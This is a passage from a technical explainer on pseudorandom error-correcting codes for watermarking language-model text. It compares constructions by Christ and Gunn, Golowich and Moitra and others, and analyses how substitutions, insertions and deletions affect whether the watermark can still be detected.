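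The seed has the same length however long the message is. With blocks of 5,600 bits, protecting a 128-bit seed takes 129 blocks, or about 720,000 bits. If the ordinary code has rate 1/2, the overall rate is about 48 per cent for a message of ten million bits, but about 0.1 per cent for a message of 1,000 bits. The constant rate therefore applies only to long messages, and a watermark that carries only a user number or a timestamp gains little from it.

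### What pseudorandomness depends on

Christ and Gunn prove robustness and soundness using probability theory alone. Only pseudorandomness needs an unproven assumption about what efficient algorithms can do. If somebody disproved that assumption, the watermark might become noticeable, but the decoder would still tolerate the same errors from a channel that does not depend on the key.

The argument for pseudorandomness first requires that G look like a uniformly random matrix, even though it satisfies the planted checks. LPN then implies that noisy combinations of G's columns look random. Let A be a random n × g matrix, s a random g-bit secret, e a noise vector whose bits are 1 with a constant probability below one half, and u a uniformly random string. LPN is the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish (A, As ⊕ e) from (A, u) with more than negligible advantage. Christ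 and Gunn give two ways to complete the argument.

With *subexponential LPN*, G has only about log² n columns, and the first step needs no assumption. A random matrix this narrow satisfies so many sparse checks by chance that planted ones are statistically undetectable. For n = 16,384 and t = 10, there are about 2¹¹⁸ possible checks. A random matrix with 80 columns satisfies each with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, so it satisfies about 2³⁸ of them.

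The drawback is that the LPN secret is now very short. If it has g bits, then n is about 2^√g, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n takes 2^O(√g) steps. Christ and Gunn must therefore assume that LPN resists algorithms that run for that many steps, not just those that run in time polynomial in g.

The alternative combines *polynomial LPN with planted XOR*. It allows G to have n^ε columns for a constant ε below 1, and LPN has to resist only polynomial-time algorithms. But a random matrix this wide satisfies almost no sparse checks by chance, so planting checks makes G statistically different from a random matrix. The planted XOR assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random matrix from a random matrix that satisfies one secret check on t positions. Christ and Gunn prove that if one planted check is undetectable in a somewhat wider matrix, then many planted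 checks are undetectable in G. Their proof adds the checks one at a time, so an algorithm that detects the full set must detect one of the additions.

LPN is a long-studied problem, but planted XOR is much newer. An early version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed planted XOR for matrices whose number of columns is proportional to n, and an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a known theorem makes that assumption false. They repaired the proof that relied on it by using narrower matrices. Their proof from subexponential LPN was unaffected.

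Ghentiyala and Guruswami weaken the planted XOR assumption by letting the planted relation fail in a few columns. To keep decoding possible, the LPN noise must shrink as this new noise grows. They prove that codes for constant error rates exist for a range of such trade-offs, but offer only what they call minor evidence that the noisy version is a weaker assumption.

These theorems also concern codes of growing length and do not give the codeword length needed to resist a given amount of computation. Alrabiah and colleagues note that every construction known in 2024 could be broken in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n). For the sparse-check code, trying every possible check takes about this long.

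### Codes from other assumptions

Golowich and Moitra base a binary code on *local weak pseudorandom functions*. Such a function takes n bits, but its output depends on at most log n of them, whose positions are secret. An observer who sees random inputs and their outputs, with some outputs flipped by noise, cannot tell the outputs from coin flips without the key. The function is called "weak" because the observer cannot choose the inputs.

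A codeword consists of many pairs, each with a fresh random input x and the noisy output F(x), followed by random padding. The encoder applies a secret mask and permutation to the whole string. The decoder reverses them and counts the pairs whose output fits the input. An editor's changes rarely touch all the relevant bits of a pair, so the output still fits slightly more than half the time. If F is the XOR of the bits at its secret positions, each pair is one sparse parity check.

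Each check in this code needs its own block of bits, whereas Christ and Gunn apply all their checks to the same n bits. With 1,024-bit inputs, ten relevant positions and 10 per cent of all bits wrong, a margin of four standard deviations requires about 8,700 pairs, or nearly nine million bits before padding. The sparse-check code needs about 5,600 bits.

Golowich and Moitra's substitution code has the advantage of relying on a weaker assumption, the existence of local weak pseudorandom functions. These are known to yield only secret-key tools, and the code is correspondingly a secret-key code, while Christ and Gunn's assumptions also yield public-key encryption. Golowich and Moitra acknowledge that nobody has formally proved a separation between the assumptions.

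Ghentiyala and Guruswami build a public-key code from Goldreich's pseudorandom generator, which computes each output bit from five input bits as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄x₅. A public diagram shows which inputs feed which outputs. The key holder hides a *hyperloop* in it, a group of about log n outputs whose first three inputs all cancel when the outputs are XORed, leaving only an XOR of the products. A product of two random bits is 0 three times out of four, so the XOR of these outputs is slightly biased towards 0, and the decoder looks for that bias.

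This code tolerates any constant error rate below one half, but its pseudorandomness is weaker than usual. It guarantees only that an observer's advantage tends to zero, which allows an advantage of 1/log₂ n, or about 5 per cent for a million bits. Standard methods for strengthening such a guarantee would destroy the robust decoding.

Ghentiyala and Guruswami also construct a secret-key code that needs no unproven assumption, provided that the observer has limited memory. Its codewords have length proportional to n, and they look random to any polynomial-time observer who reads them as a stream and can store at most about n^1.5 bits. This memory limit is too low for most watermarking, since generative models usually need more working memory than that.

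### Attackers who can query the encoder and decoder

These proofs do not cover adaptive attackers, who may have studied many codewords or have the public key. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code survives such attackers, and Alrabiah and colleagues proved it for a slightly modified version in which the encoder flips a fixed number of bits. The zero-bit code withstands an attacker who has the public key and changes any fraction of the bits below one half.

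The proof uses the fact that a narrow G satisfies many more sparse checks than the decoder uses. To an attacker who has only G, the secret checks are equally likely to be any of these. Alrabiah and colleagues show that any error pattern within the limit leaves noticeably more than half of all these checks satisfied, even if the attacker designed it knowing G. The secret checks, as a random selection, then almost certainly show the same bias. But an attacker who has the secret checks can defeat the decoder by changing a vanishing fraction of the bits, so a provider cannot safely publish the detection key.

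A code with two or more messages cannot tolerate such an attacker changing a quarter of the bits. Two 1,000-bit codewords that carry different messages both look random, so they differ in about 500 places. The attacker copies 250 of those places from one codeword and 250 from the other, producing a string about 250 changes away from each. The decoder can return at most one of the two messages. Alrabiah and colleagues build a single-bit code that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. It has one pair of keys for each message, and the decoder returns a message only if exactly one of the two sets of checks detects a codeword.

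Security against attackers who can also submit strings to the decoder requires a stronger definition. Alrabiah and colleagues describe an ideal service that answers every encoding request with a fresh random string and stores the message with it. The service compares each string submitted for decoding with all the strings it has issued. If an issued string differs from the submitted one in at most a fraction δ of its bits, the service returns the stored message. Otherwise it returns ⊥. A secret-key code is *ideal* if no efficient attacker can distinguish its encoder and decoder from this service. The definition covers pseudorandomness, soundness and robustness.

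A decoder can fail this test by correcting too many errors, because its answers may reveal information about the key if it sometimes succeeds beyond the limit δ. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore give the decoder a sharp cut-off. The encoder includes a random seed with the message and applies a keyed pseudorandom function to both to generate all its other random choices. After decoding, the key holder can reconstruct the original codeword, count the differences and reject the string if there are too many. The same function produces an authentication tag, which stops an attacker from creating a string that decodes to a message the encoder never sent.

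This conversion works for any secret-key single-bit code that survives adaptive attackers, and needs no further assumption. Applied to the single-bit code above, it gives constant-rate ideal codes for every δ below one quarter, assuming subexponential LPN. The public-key version is weaker. Its attackers know the encoding key, including any permutation in it, so they can aim their changes at the part that carries the seed. Alrabiah and colleagues protect that part with a second error-correcting code, so the construction tolerates at most a 1/32 fraction of changes. Their security proof also treats a public hash function as perfectly random.

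## What insertions and deletions do to these codes

The decoder of the sparse-check code reads each secret check at fixed positions, so every symbol must stay where the encoder put it. A substitution affects only the checks that cover the changed symbol. A deletion moves every later symbol one place earlier, so the decoder reads the wrong bits for any check that uses positions after the deletion.

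### One missing bit

Consider a codeword of 12 bits, without mask or noise, that satisfies four secret checks on three positions each:

101011001111

An editor deletes the fourth bit, which leaves

10111001111

| Secret check | Bits before the deletion | Bits after the deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Holds |
| 2, 6, 9 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Fails |
| 3, 7, 10 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Holds by chance |
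| 5, 8, 11 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Fails |

No check covers position 4, so flipping that bit would not have broken any of them. Deleting it changes which bits three of the four checks read, even though all 11 remaining bits are correct. The check on positions 2, 6 and 9 now reads the original bits 2, 7 and 10. No planted rule connects those three bits, so they contain an even number of 1s in only about half of codewords.

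In a full-size code with ten positions per check, a deletion halfway through the codeword leaves intact only the checks that lie wholly in the first half, which are 1/2¹⁰ of the total, or about one in 1,000. The rest pass or fail at random. The deletion does as much damage as flipping a quarter of all the bits, because each bit in the second half is replaced by its neighbour, which differs from it half the time. If 10 per cent of the bits are also wrong, the deletion raises the number of checks needed for a margin of four standard deviations from 5,600 to about 5.9 billion. Later deletions leave more checks intact, with the share rising from one in ten billion for a deletion one tenth of the way through to 35 per cent for one nine tenths of the way through.

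An insertion shortly after a deletion limits the damage, since only the symbols between the two are out of place. If an editor makes 250 insertions and 250 deletions at random places in 10,000 symbols, however, the shifts rarely cancel, and on average only about 5.6 per cent of the symbols end up in their original positions. The bias of a ten-position check is then about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Huang and colleagues conclude that sparse parity checks, the basis of most codes against substitutions, "break down completely" under edits.

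### Searching for the right shift

A decoder can repair a single deletion by trial and error. It inserts a dummy bit at each possible place, counts the checks that hold, and reports a codeword if any attempt passes. When the dummy is in the right place, all the other bits are back in position and only the dummy can be wrong. A codeword of 10,000 bits takes 10,000 attempts with one deletion, about 50 million with two, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ with five. For any fixed number of edits k, the search grows like n^k, where n is the length of the codeword. With 500 deletions, 5 per cent of the bits, there are about 10⁸⁶⁰ possibilities.

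Each shift the decoder tries also adds a chance of a false alarm. If an unrelated text passes the threshold once in 30,000 times, trying 10,000 shifts could raise the false alarm rate to as much as one in three. The decoder would need a higher threshold, and therefore more checks and a longer codeword.

The dummy bit doesn't have to go in exactly the right place. If it is 50 places off, only those 50 symbols stay shifted, and about 25 of them are wrong. Trying every hundredth place is therefore enough for a handful of edits, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of edits.

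Codewords short enough for some to escape editing altogether would have few independent checks and could eventually be seen to repeat. If an editor changes 5 per cent of the symbols at random, the longest untouched stretch is typically only about 120 symbols in a text of 10,000 and about 210 in a text of a million. A codeword of 5,600 bits would escape with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁵, while one of 120 bits has room for only about 119 independent checks. Because the longest stretch grows only like log n, the codewords that fit into it come from a set of polynomial size, small enough for an efficient observer to see repeats eventually.

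Alignment is much easier when the decoder has the original string. It can then compute the longest common subsequence of the original and received strings in about n² steps, or 100 million for 10,000 symbols, regardless of the number of edits. The decoder of a pseudorandom code does not have the original string, because every codeword is new and the key contains only the checks. The classical remedies for lost synchronisation all put something into the codeword that the decoder has in advance.

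### Markers

The oldest remedy is to mark the boundaries between blocks. Schulman and Zuckerman's code and several of its successors put long runs of zeros between short codewords. The decoder cuts the string at these runs and reads each block from its own start, so a deletion damages only the block that contains it.

Huang and colleagues reject markers such as runs of zeros because an observer can detect them as easily as the decoder can. Suppose a codeword consists of 100 blocks of 100 bits, each followed by 20 zeros. The codeword contains at least 100 runs of 20 zeros, while a random string of the same 12,000 bits has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing even one.

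Keeping the marker secret does not solve the problem. If the provider replaces the zeros with a secret 20-bit pattern, that pattern occurs 100 times in each string, whereas by chance it would occur about once in 100 strings. An observer can detect the repetition without knowing the pattern. If the provider instead uses a different secret pattern at each boundary but keeps the same set for every codeword, two codewords will agree in about 7,000 of their 12,000 bits. That is 18 standard deviations above the 6,000 expected by chance.

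Other codes spread the known material over the whole string. *Modular non-repeating codes for DNA storage* (2016) describes one such method, by Matthew Davey and David MacKay. The encoder converts the message into a string with few 1s and XORs it with a pilot sequence that the decoder also has. Davey and MacKay called this sequence a "watermark". Most of it arrives unchanged, so the decoder can detect where symbols are missing. According to *Reliable communication over non-binary insertion/deletion channels* (2012), one advantage is that the decoder does not need to know where the blocks begin.

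XORing two of these codewords cancels the pilot sequence. If 10 per cent of the bits in each converted message are 1s, the codewords agree in 82 per cent of their positions, whereas random strings agree in half. Two codewords of 1,000 bits are more than enough to detect the difference.

Christ and Gunn also rule out a common technique that builds long codewords from many pieces of a small, fixed size. If each piece is one of 16 permitted ten-bit strings, an observer who splits the codeword into ten-bit pieces finds only 16 of the 1,024 possible strings.

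### Synchronisation strings

A more recent remedy attaches a label to every symbol. Haeupler and Shahrasbi introduced it in *Synchronization Strings* (2017). The sender and receiver agree on a string of labels in advance, and the sender transmits each message symbol together with the label for its position. Suppose the labels are

a b c a c b

and the third symbol disappears. The receiver sees the labels a b a c b. The only way to fit these into the agreed string leaves a gap at position 3, so the receiver knows which message symbol is missing and where the others belong.

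The labels must not allow a second, equally good fit. In a *synchronisation string*, the edit distance between any two adjacent stretches, counting insertions and deletions, is more than a fixed fraction of their combined length. Avoiding immediate repetition is not enough. *Synchronization Strings over the Optimal Alphabet* gives the example 0102012021020120. No block in it occurs twice in a row, but its two halves differ in only one symbol, so a receiver could easily confuse them.

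With suitable labels, the receiver can assign positions to the symbols by repeatedly computing longest common subsequences. An ordinary error-correcting code then corrects the few misplaced symbols and fills the gaps. This turns k insertions and deletions into little more than k "half-errors", where a gap counts as one and a wrong symbol as two. Haeupler and Shahrasbi show that such labels are easy to find, because a random string over a large enough alphabet almost always has a slightly weaker property that suffices.

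The first difficulty for a watermark is that the labels alone would use up the text's entropy, leaving none for the codeword. *Synchronization Strings over the Optimal Alphabet* proves that three labels are enough for strings of any length, and earlier work had shown that two are not. Three labels take log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per position, but ordinary text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

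A more basic problem is that the labels are the same in every codeword. If there are three possible labels, any two codewords have matching labels at every position, whereas random labels would match at about a third of them. Golowich and Moitra avoid synchronisation strings for this reason. Masking the labels with a fixed secret string does not help, because the masked labels are also the same in every codeword.

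Drawing new random labels for every codeword would hide them perfectly, but the decoder would need to know which labels were drawn. The provider would have to hide that information in the same text and make it survive the same edits, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, already requires a pseudorandom code for edits. Their own codes reduce the amount to send by using a short seed from which both sides generate the labels, but they first require another code that lets the decoder recover the seed after edits.

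A compromise is to choose each codeword's label string at random from a fixed set. With 1,000 strings in the set, the decoder can try them all, but an observer will see one repeated after about 40 codewords.

### The mask and the permutation

The decoder needs alignment even before it counts any checks, because it first has to undo the secret mask and, in codes made of several blocks, the secret permutation. Both steps treat the tenth received symbol as the tenth transmitted one.

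After a deletion, the decoder XORs every later symbol with the mask bit meant for its neighbour. That bit differs from the correct one half the time, so the unmasked bits are random. This makes decoding fail even for codes that would otherwise tolerate a shift. If an encoder repeats each message bit 100 times, a shift by one place changes at most one bit in 100, because most bits equal their neighbours. If the codeword is also masked, the same shift makes about half of the bits wrong.

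The permutation that protects the code from concentrated substitutions also spreads this damage across every block. In the earlier example of a codeword with ten blocks of 5,600 bits, suppose an editor deletes one bit halfway through. Without the permutation, the first five blocks would be intact, and a zero-bit decoder needs only one intact block. The permutation puts about half of each block's bits in the shifted part of the transmitted string. About half of those are wrong, so each block has errors in about a quarter of its bits, and a decoder that can handle 10 per cent errors per block fails on all ten.

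Christ, Golowich and colleagues face the same problem with a different kind of code. To correct substitutions, their decoder inverts the secret permutations and then runs the underlying code's standard decoder. But they call robustness to edits "a far more significant challenge".

### Counting local patterns

Some watermarks cope with insertions and deletions quite well, but users can notice them. One family avoids positions altogether. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the previous token to seed a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. In the strict version, which splits the vocabulary in half, the model may write only green tokens. The detector recomputes the list for each token and counts how many are green. If G of T tokens are green, the score is

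z = 2(G − T/2) / √T,

which is the number of standard deviations above what an unrelated text would produce.

A deletion is almost harmless here because the colour of a token depends only on that token and the one before it. Suppose an editor deletes 50 scattered tokens from a strictly watermarked text of 1,000. Of the 950 that remain, 50 have a new predecessor, and about half of those turn red. This leaves about 925 green tokens and a score of about 29. Even if an editor knows the lists and replaces 200 tokens as harmfully as possible, at most 400 tokens turn red and the score is still 6.3.

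The strict rule damages the text, since "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". A softer rule adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled. With δ = 2 and lists of equal size, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 per cent of texts of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, at a theoretical false alarm rate of about one in 30,000. Most of the texts they missed had low entropy.

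The softer rule still distorts the model. Suppose the original model writes "quick" with probability 60 per cent and "fast" with probability 40 per cent. The probability of "fast" rises to 83 per cent if only "fast" is green, and falls to 8 per cent if only "quick" is green. Since the list depends on the previous token, a user who collects many continuations of the same word can see which ones the model favours.

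Deriving the list from more of the preceding tokens hides the bias better but makes the watermark more fragile. With one preceding token and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion pairs to tabulate, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that an attacker could at least partly uncover many lists. With five, there are too many combinations to tabulate, but each changed token randomises the lists for the next five tokens. Christ and Gunn identify this design with their own simple code, which computes each bit from the ℓ bits before it and has the same trade-off.

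The emoji trick also defeats the version that uses one preceding token. Each word's list depends on the emoji before it, so deleting the emojis makes the detector use the wrong list for every word.

### Aligning text to a stored key

In a second family of schemes, the decoder has the known string it needs. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a long sequence of random values as the key. Each response starts at a random point in the sequence and uses one element per token. In the more powerful version, each element contains a random number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software raises each token's number to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and writes the token with the largest result (*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, 2023).

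If "quick" has p = 0.6 and ξ = 0.5, its result is about 0.31. If "fast" has p = 0.4 and ξ = 0.8, its result is about 0.57, so the software writes "fast". Over random values of ξ, each token comes up with exactly its original probability, so a single response has the same distribution as one from the original model. The detector's signal is that tokens in the text tend to have high numbers in the matching key elements.

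The detector looks for the watermark by comparing stretches of the text with every part of the key. It may match a token with a key element, or skip either one for a fixed penalty. If a token has been deleted, the detector skips one key element, adds the penalty once and matches the rest as before. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the watermark in 35 tokens from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B after random edits to between 40 and 50 per cent of the tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Results were weaker for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers have less entropy. The detector recognised only about a quarter of its responses, which had a median length of about 100 tokens.

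These experiments go well beyond what the paper proves. Its guarantee for insertions and deletions becomes meaningless once the edit rate exceeds roughly 1/log k, where k is the length of the stretches the detector compares. This limit falls as k grows, so using longer stretches does not make the proof work for a constant edit rate.

The fixed key also exposes the watermark. For a given prompt, the starting point in the key determines the whole response, so with n starting points, responses begin to repeat after about √n requests. Partial overlaps come sooner: with a key of a million elements and responses of 200 tokens, two responses are likely to share a stretch of the key after about 70 requests, and the shared elements favour the same tokens in both.

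A longer key delays the repeats but slows the detector. Comparing a 200-token text with a key of a million elements, in stretches of 50 tokens, takes on the order of 500 billion steps. To keep the distortion negligible over a million requests, the key would need far more than 2 × 10¹⁴ elements, and the detector's work would grow in proportion. Christ and Gunn observe that no efficient scheme of this type can prevent an observer from finding repeats. If the provider stores ℓ random strings and uses one for each response, the detector has to try all ℓ, while an observer needs only about √ℓ responses to see a repeat.

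### A guide that only the key holder can see

Suppose an efficient procedure that does not use the key finds some guide to position, such as a block boundary, with probability a in a codeword and probability b in a random string. Anyone could run it to tell the two apart with advantage |a − b|, so pseudorandomness requires this difference to be negligible. But a guide that appears equally often in random strings cannot be used to work out where a codeword's symbols belong, so the decoder has to use the key to align the text.

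Anyone who compares codewords can discover a secret guide if it repeats, so the guide has to look like new random bits each time, even to somebody who has seen many codewords. The key holder has to recognise it after edits have moved and damaged it. If the key holder also almost never finds it in unrelated text, the guide is itself a zero-bit pseudorandom code that survives edits.

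## Codes for random deletions and for large alphabets

A decoder does not need a guide to position if approximate positions are good enough or if positions carry no information. Christ and Gunn's code for random deletions needs only approximate positions. Golowich and Moitra's code for arbitrary edits ignores positions but needs a very large alphabet. Both start from a binary code for substitutions and embed its codeword in another string, so that edits appear to the substitution decoder as wrong bits.

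### Spreading each bit over a block

If an encoder repeats every bit 1,000 times and a channel deletes 10 per cent of the bits at random, each run shrinks to about 900 bits. A decoder can cut the received string into equal pieces and take the majority in each. The long runs would give the code away, however. Christ and Gunn keep the majority vote but drop the runs. Their *majority code* works as follows:

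1. The encoder produces a hidden codeword of n bits with a code for substitutions.
2. It replaces each hidden bit with a random block of m bits, where m is odd, in which that bit is in the majority.
3. The decoder cuts the received string into n pieces of nearly equal length, takes the majority in each piece, and passes the n results to the substitution decoder.

Exactly half of all strings of odd length have more 1s than 0s, so if the hidden bit is a coin flip, the block is a uniformly random string. The hidden codeword looks like coin flips to anyone without the key, so the blocks look random too.

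Suppose the hidden bits are 110 and the blocks are 10110, 01101 and 00100. If the channel deletes the third and eleventh bits, the decoder receives 1010011010100. It cuts this into 10100, 1101 and 0100, takes a majority vote in each, and reads 010, so the first bit is wrong. Because the vote recovers only an approximation of the hidden string, that string must come from an error-correcting code.

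In a random block of 10,000 bits, the majority leads by only about 80 on average. Random deletions hit both sides almost equally, so this small lead often survives. If the pieces stay aligned with their blocks, the normal approximation gives the probability that a piece still has the right majority as

1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin((1 − 2q) · √(1 − p)),

where p is the deletion rate and q is the probability that a surviving bit is flipped. With no flips, the vote is right 90 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the bits vanish, and still 60 per cent of the time when 90 per cent vanish. If sampling has also flipped 20 per cent of the bits, 10 per cent deletions leave 69 per cent of the votes right.

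The pieces don't line up exactly with the blocks, because one half of the string may lose slightly more bits than the other. Near the middle, the cuts are typically off by about √(nm · p(1 − p))/2 bits. At a deletion rate of 10 per cent, this error is a sixth of a piece if m = n. If m is a hundred times smaller than n, the error is more than one and a half pieces, and many pieces contain nothing from the right block. The blocks must therefore get longer as their number grows. Christ and Gunn's proof takes m to be at least proportional to n · log⁶ n, which makes the whole string longer than n² bits. Even without the logarithmic factor, 6,000 hidden bits would need a string of 36 million bits.

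Christ and Gunn prove that the majority code, given a strong enough substitution code, survives any constant deletion rate below one combined with any constant flip rate below one half. The code keeps the binary alphabet and works with public keys. It also gave the first undetectable watermark that resists a harder form of the emoji trick, in which the user asks for emojis at random places. Christ and Gunn say that earlier undetectable schemes can easily be repaired to resist emojis at regular intervals, but they know of no repair for random ones.

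### Deletions and texts that the proof does not cover

Deleting a single passage is enough to make the vote fail. Suppose a codeword has 6,000 blocks and an editor removes the first 5 per cent. The decoder divides the remainder into 6,000 pieces, and only about the last 20 overlap with the right block.

An editor who can see the codeword needs far fewer deletions. The block boundaries are not secret, so the editor can count the 1s and 0s in each block. In a block of 10,000 bits, deleting about 80 of whichever bit is more common usually reverses the vote. Doing this in half the blocks removes only 0.4 per cent of all bits but leaves about half the hidden bits wrong.

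Predictable words can do similar damage even if nobody edits the text. Suppose each token carries one fixed bit, and the model was certain to write many of the words in a block of 10,000 tokens. If the predictable words with bit 1 outnumber those with bit 0 by 300, they outweigh the hidden lead of about 80, and the decoder reads 1 regardless of the hidden bit. A secret mask would scramble these fixed bits, but the decoder could not remove the mask after deletions.

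Christ and Gunn's watermark theorem for deletions therefore assumes that sampling errors are independent. They call text that meets this assumption "variable", which roughly means that it has high entropy and few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra object that decades of linguistic research contradict the assumption.

### Symbols that name positions

Golowich and Moitra's *indexing code* makes each symbol the number of a position in the hidden codeword that holds a 1. Take the hidden codeword 01101001, which has 1s at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. The encoder lists these numbers in random order with some repeats, for example as

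5 2 8 3 5 8

The decoder starts with eight 0s and writes a 1 at every position that appears in the list.

| Change | Received symbols | Recovered bits | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 2 8 3 5 8 | 01101001 | 0 |
| Delete the 3 | 5 2 8 5 8 | 01001001 | 1 |
| Delete the first 5 | 2 8 3 5 8 | 01101001 | 0 |
| Insert a 7 | 5 2 7 8 3 5 8 | 01101011 | 1 |
| Replace the 2 with a 6 | 5 6 8 3 5 8 | 00101101 | 2 |
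| Swap the two halves | 3 5 8 5 2 8 | 01101001 | 0 |

A deletion can remove the only mention of at most one position, and an insertion can add at most one new position. A substitution can do both, so it changes at most two bits. Moving a passage within the codeword changes none of these bits, although it may count as hundreds of edits in edit distance. However, the alphabet needs at least one symbol for every bit of the hidden codeword.

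### Keeping the list uniformly random

The list must look like a uniformly random string over the large alphabet, and this requirement determines its length. A random list of m symbols misses any given one of the n positions with probability (1 − 1/n)^m, or about e^(−m/n). The hidden codeword looks random, so about half of its positions hold a 0 and should be missing from the list. Setting e^(−m/n) = 1/2 gives m = ln 2 · n, or about 0.69n. For n = 10,000, the list has 6,932 symbols, about 5,000 of them different. In the 8-bit example, rounding up gives six symbols.

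Choosing random entries from the correct positions would still leave a trace. With n = 10,000, the number of 1s in a random binary string has a standard deviation of 50, but the number of different symbols in a random list has a standard deviation of only about 28. An observer who counted the different symbols in many codewords might notice the excess variation.

Golowich and Moitra avoid this by starting from a uniformly random list and renaming its symbols. Suppose the random list is

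5 1 8 3 5 8

The list contains position 1, where the hidden codeword has a 0, and lacks position 2, where the codeword has a 1. The encoder replaces every 1 in the list with a 2, which gives the list from the example. When several positions are wrong and several are missing, the encoder pairs wrong positions with missing ones at random until either kind runs out.

If the hidden bits are coin flips, the final list is exactly uniform. Renaming leaves the pattern of repeats unchanged, so this pattern has the same distribution as in a random list. The procedure also treats all positions alike, so any two lists with the same pattern are equally likely. Replacing the coin flips with a pseudorandom codeword makes no noticeable difference, as with the sampling rule for single bits.

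The encoder cannot always make the list match the hidden codeword perfectly. If the random list has five different symbols and the hidden codeword has only four 1s, one position remains wrong. For n = 10,000, the mismatch is typically about 60 positions, or 0.6 per cent, and this percentage shrinks as n grows.

### Many secret names for each position

Since an edit changes at most two hidden bits, Golowich and Moitra's simplest argument covers edits to just under a quarter of the symbols. A more careful count raises this to 36 per cent, because the list is shorter than the hidden codeword. An editor who knows which symbol stands for which position can reach that limit by replacing symbols that occur once with symbols that do not occur at all. When n = 10,000, the list has 6,932 symbols, and 2,500 such replacements make half of the hidden bits wrong.

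This is not enough for a watermark, because sampling with a large alphabet already replaces most of the symbols. Golowich and Moitra therefore enlarge the alphabet to ρn symbols and use a secret random map ψ to assign ρ of them to each position. For each position on its list, the encoder writes one of that position's symbols at random, and the decoder uses ψ to translate the symbols back to positions.

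Without ψ, an editor cannot target positions that hold a 0. About half of the replacement symbols stand for positions already on the list, and these add no error. A codeword does not reveal ψ, because its symbols look uniformly random under every possible ψ.

The effect can be calculated. If ρ is large, a set of k symbols contains no name of a given position with probability about e^(−k/n). Suppose an editor replaces a fraction s of the symbols. The received list then misses a position with probability 1/2. If it does, the original list had the position with probability 1 − 2^(−s), because only the replaced symbols could have named it. The opposite error is equally likely, so the expected share of wrong hidden bits is

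1 − 2^(−s).

The fraction of hidden bits that are wrong stays below one half until the editor has replaced every symbol. Deleting symbols without replacing them causes slightly fewer errors, and deleting 90 per cent of them leaves 43 per cent of the hidden bits wrong.

| Symbols replaced | Hidden bits wrong | Hidden bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 46% | 5 × 10²⁴ |

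The last column assumes sparse parity checks on ten positions and a margin of four standard deviations, and it ignores the noise that the encoder adds. Because the alphabet has at least one symbol per hidden bit, these numbers are also minimum alphabet sizes. With these checks, a code that survives the replacement of half its symbols would need an alphabet of billions of symbols.

Golowich and Moitra state the general result as Theorem 4.1. Suppose a binary pseudorandom code with n-bit codewords survives every channel that substitutes at most a fraction 1/2 − p₀ of those bits. There are constants C₀ and C such that, if p₀ < 1/(10C) and ρ ≥ C₀/p₀, the indexing code built from it is a pseudorandom code with an alphabet of ρn symbols and codewords of at most n symbols. This code survives any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions totaling at most a fraction 1 − C · p₀ of the codeword's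 length.

The code can tolerate this many edits and still be sound because its alphabet is so large. An unrelated string shares only a small fraction of its symbols with a given codeword, so the decoder can distinguish it from an edited codeword even if only a tenth of the codeword remains intact.

The proof takes C to be at least 300, so p₀ must be below 1/3,000. The substitution code must then tolerate almost 49.97 per cent wrong bits, and the indexing code survives edits to at least 90 per cent of its symbols. The proof also needs more than 24,000 names per position and a hidden codeword of more than 10¹⁸ bits. These constants are very loose, but they show that the theorem describes how the code behaves as its length grows and does not give parameters for a working system.

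Golowich and Moitra say that their arguments apply equally to public-key codes. But the encoder needs the map ψ, so a public encoding key would have to contain it. An editor who read ψ from the key could use the attack that needs only 36 per cent of the symbols.

### Steering tokens with a large alphabet

To use the indexing code in a language model, Golowich and Moitra first choose a secret random *hash function*, which assigns one code symbol to each token in the model's vocabulary. Let Σ be the code's alphabet, and let P(σ) be the total probability of all tokens that the function assigns to the symbol σ. If the next codeword symbol is x, the sampler does the following:

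1. With probability min(1, |Σ| · P(x)), it keeps x.
2. Otherwise it draws another symbol from those with P(σ) > 1/|Σ|, with probabilities proportional to P(σ) − 1/|Σ|.
3. It draws a token from those assigned to the chosen symbol, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

Suppose "quick", "fast", "swift" and "rapid" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and belong to four different code symbols. The sampler always keeps the symbol for "quick" or "fast", keeps the one for "swift" 60 per cent of the time, and keeps the one for "rapid" 20 per cent of the time. If all four symbols are equally likely, it keeps the codeword's symbol 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining 30 per cent, it writes "quick" five times out of six and "fast" otherwise. It therefore writes "quick" with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as the original model does. With two code symbols, this is the same as Christ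 and Gunn's rule for single bits.

The hash function matters when the model concentrates probability on a small part of its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has a million tokens and the model samples uniformly from 1,000 of them, which gives half of the maximum entropy. If every token were its own code symbol, the codeword's symbol would be one of those 1,000 only once in 1,000 times. If the function maps the million tokens to ten symbols, each symbol receives about 100 of the likely tokens, and the sampler can follow the codeword about 96 per cent of the time. But the indexing code needs far more than ten symbols, and the vocabulary has to be much larger than that alphabet.

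Golowich and Moitra's Theorem 5.1 makes this precise. Let V be the model's vocabulary, let n be the length of a codeword, which may be at most |Σ|, and let α and p be numbers between 0 and 1. There are two conditions:

- The vocabulary satisfies |V| ≥ (8|Σ|/α)^(2/α).
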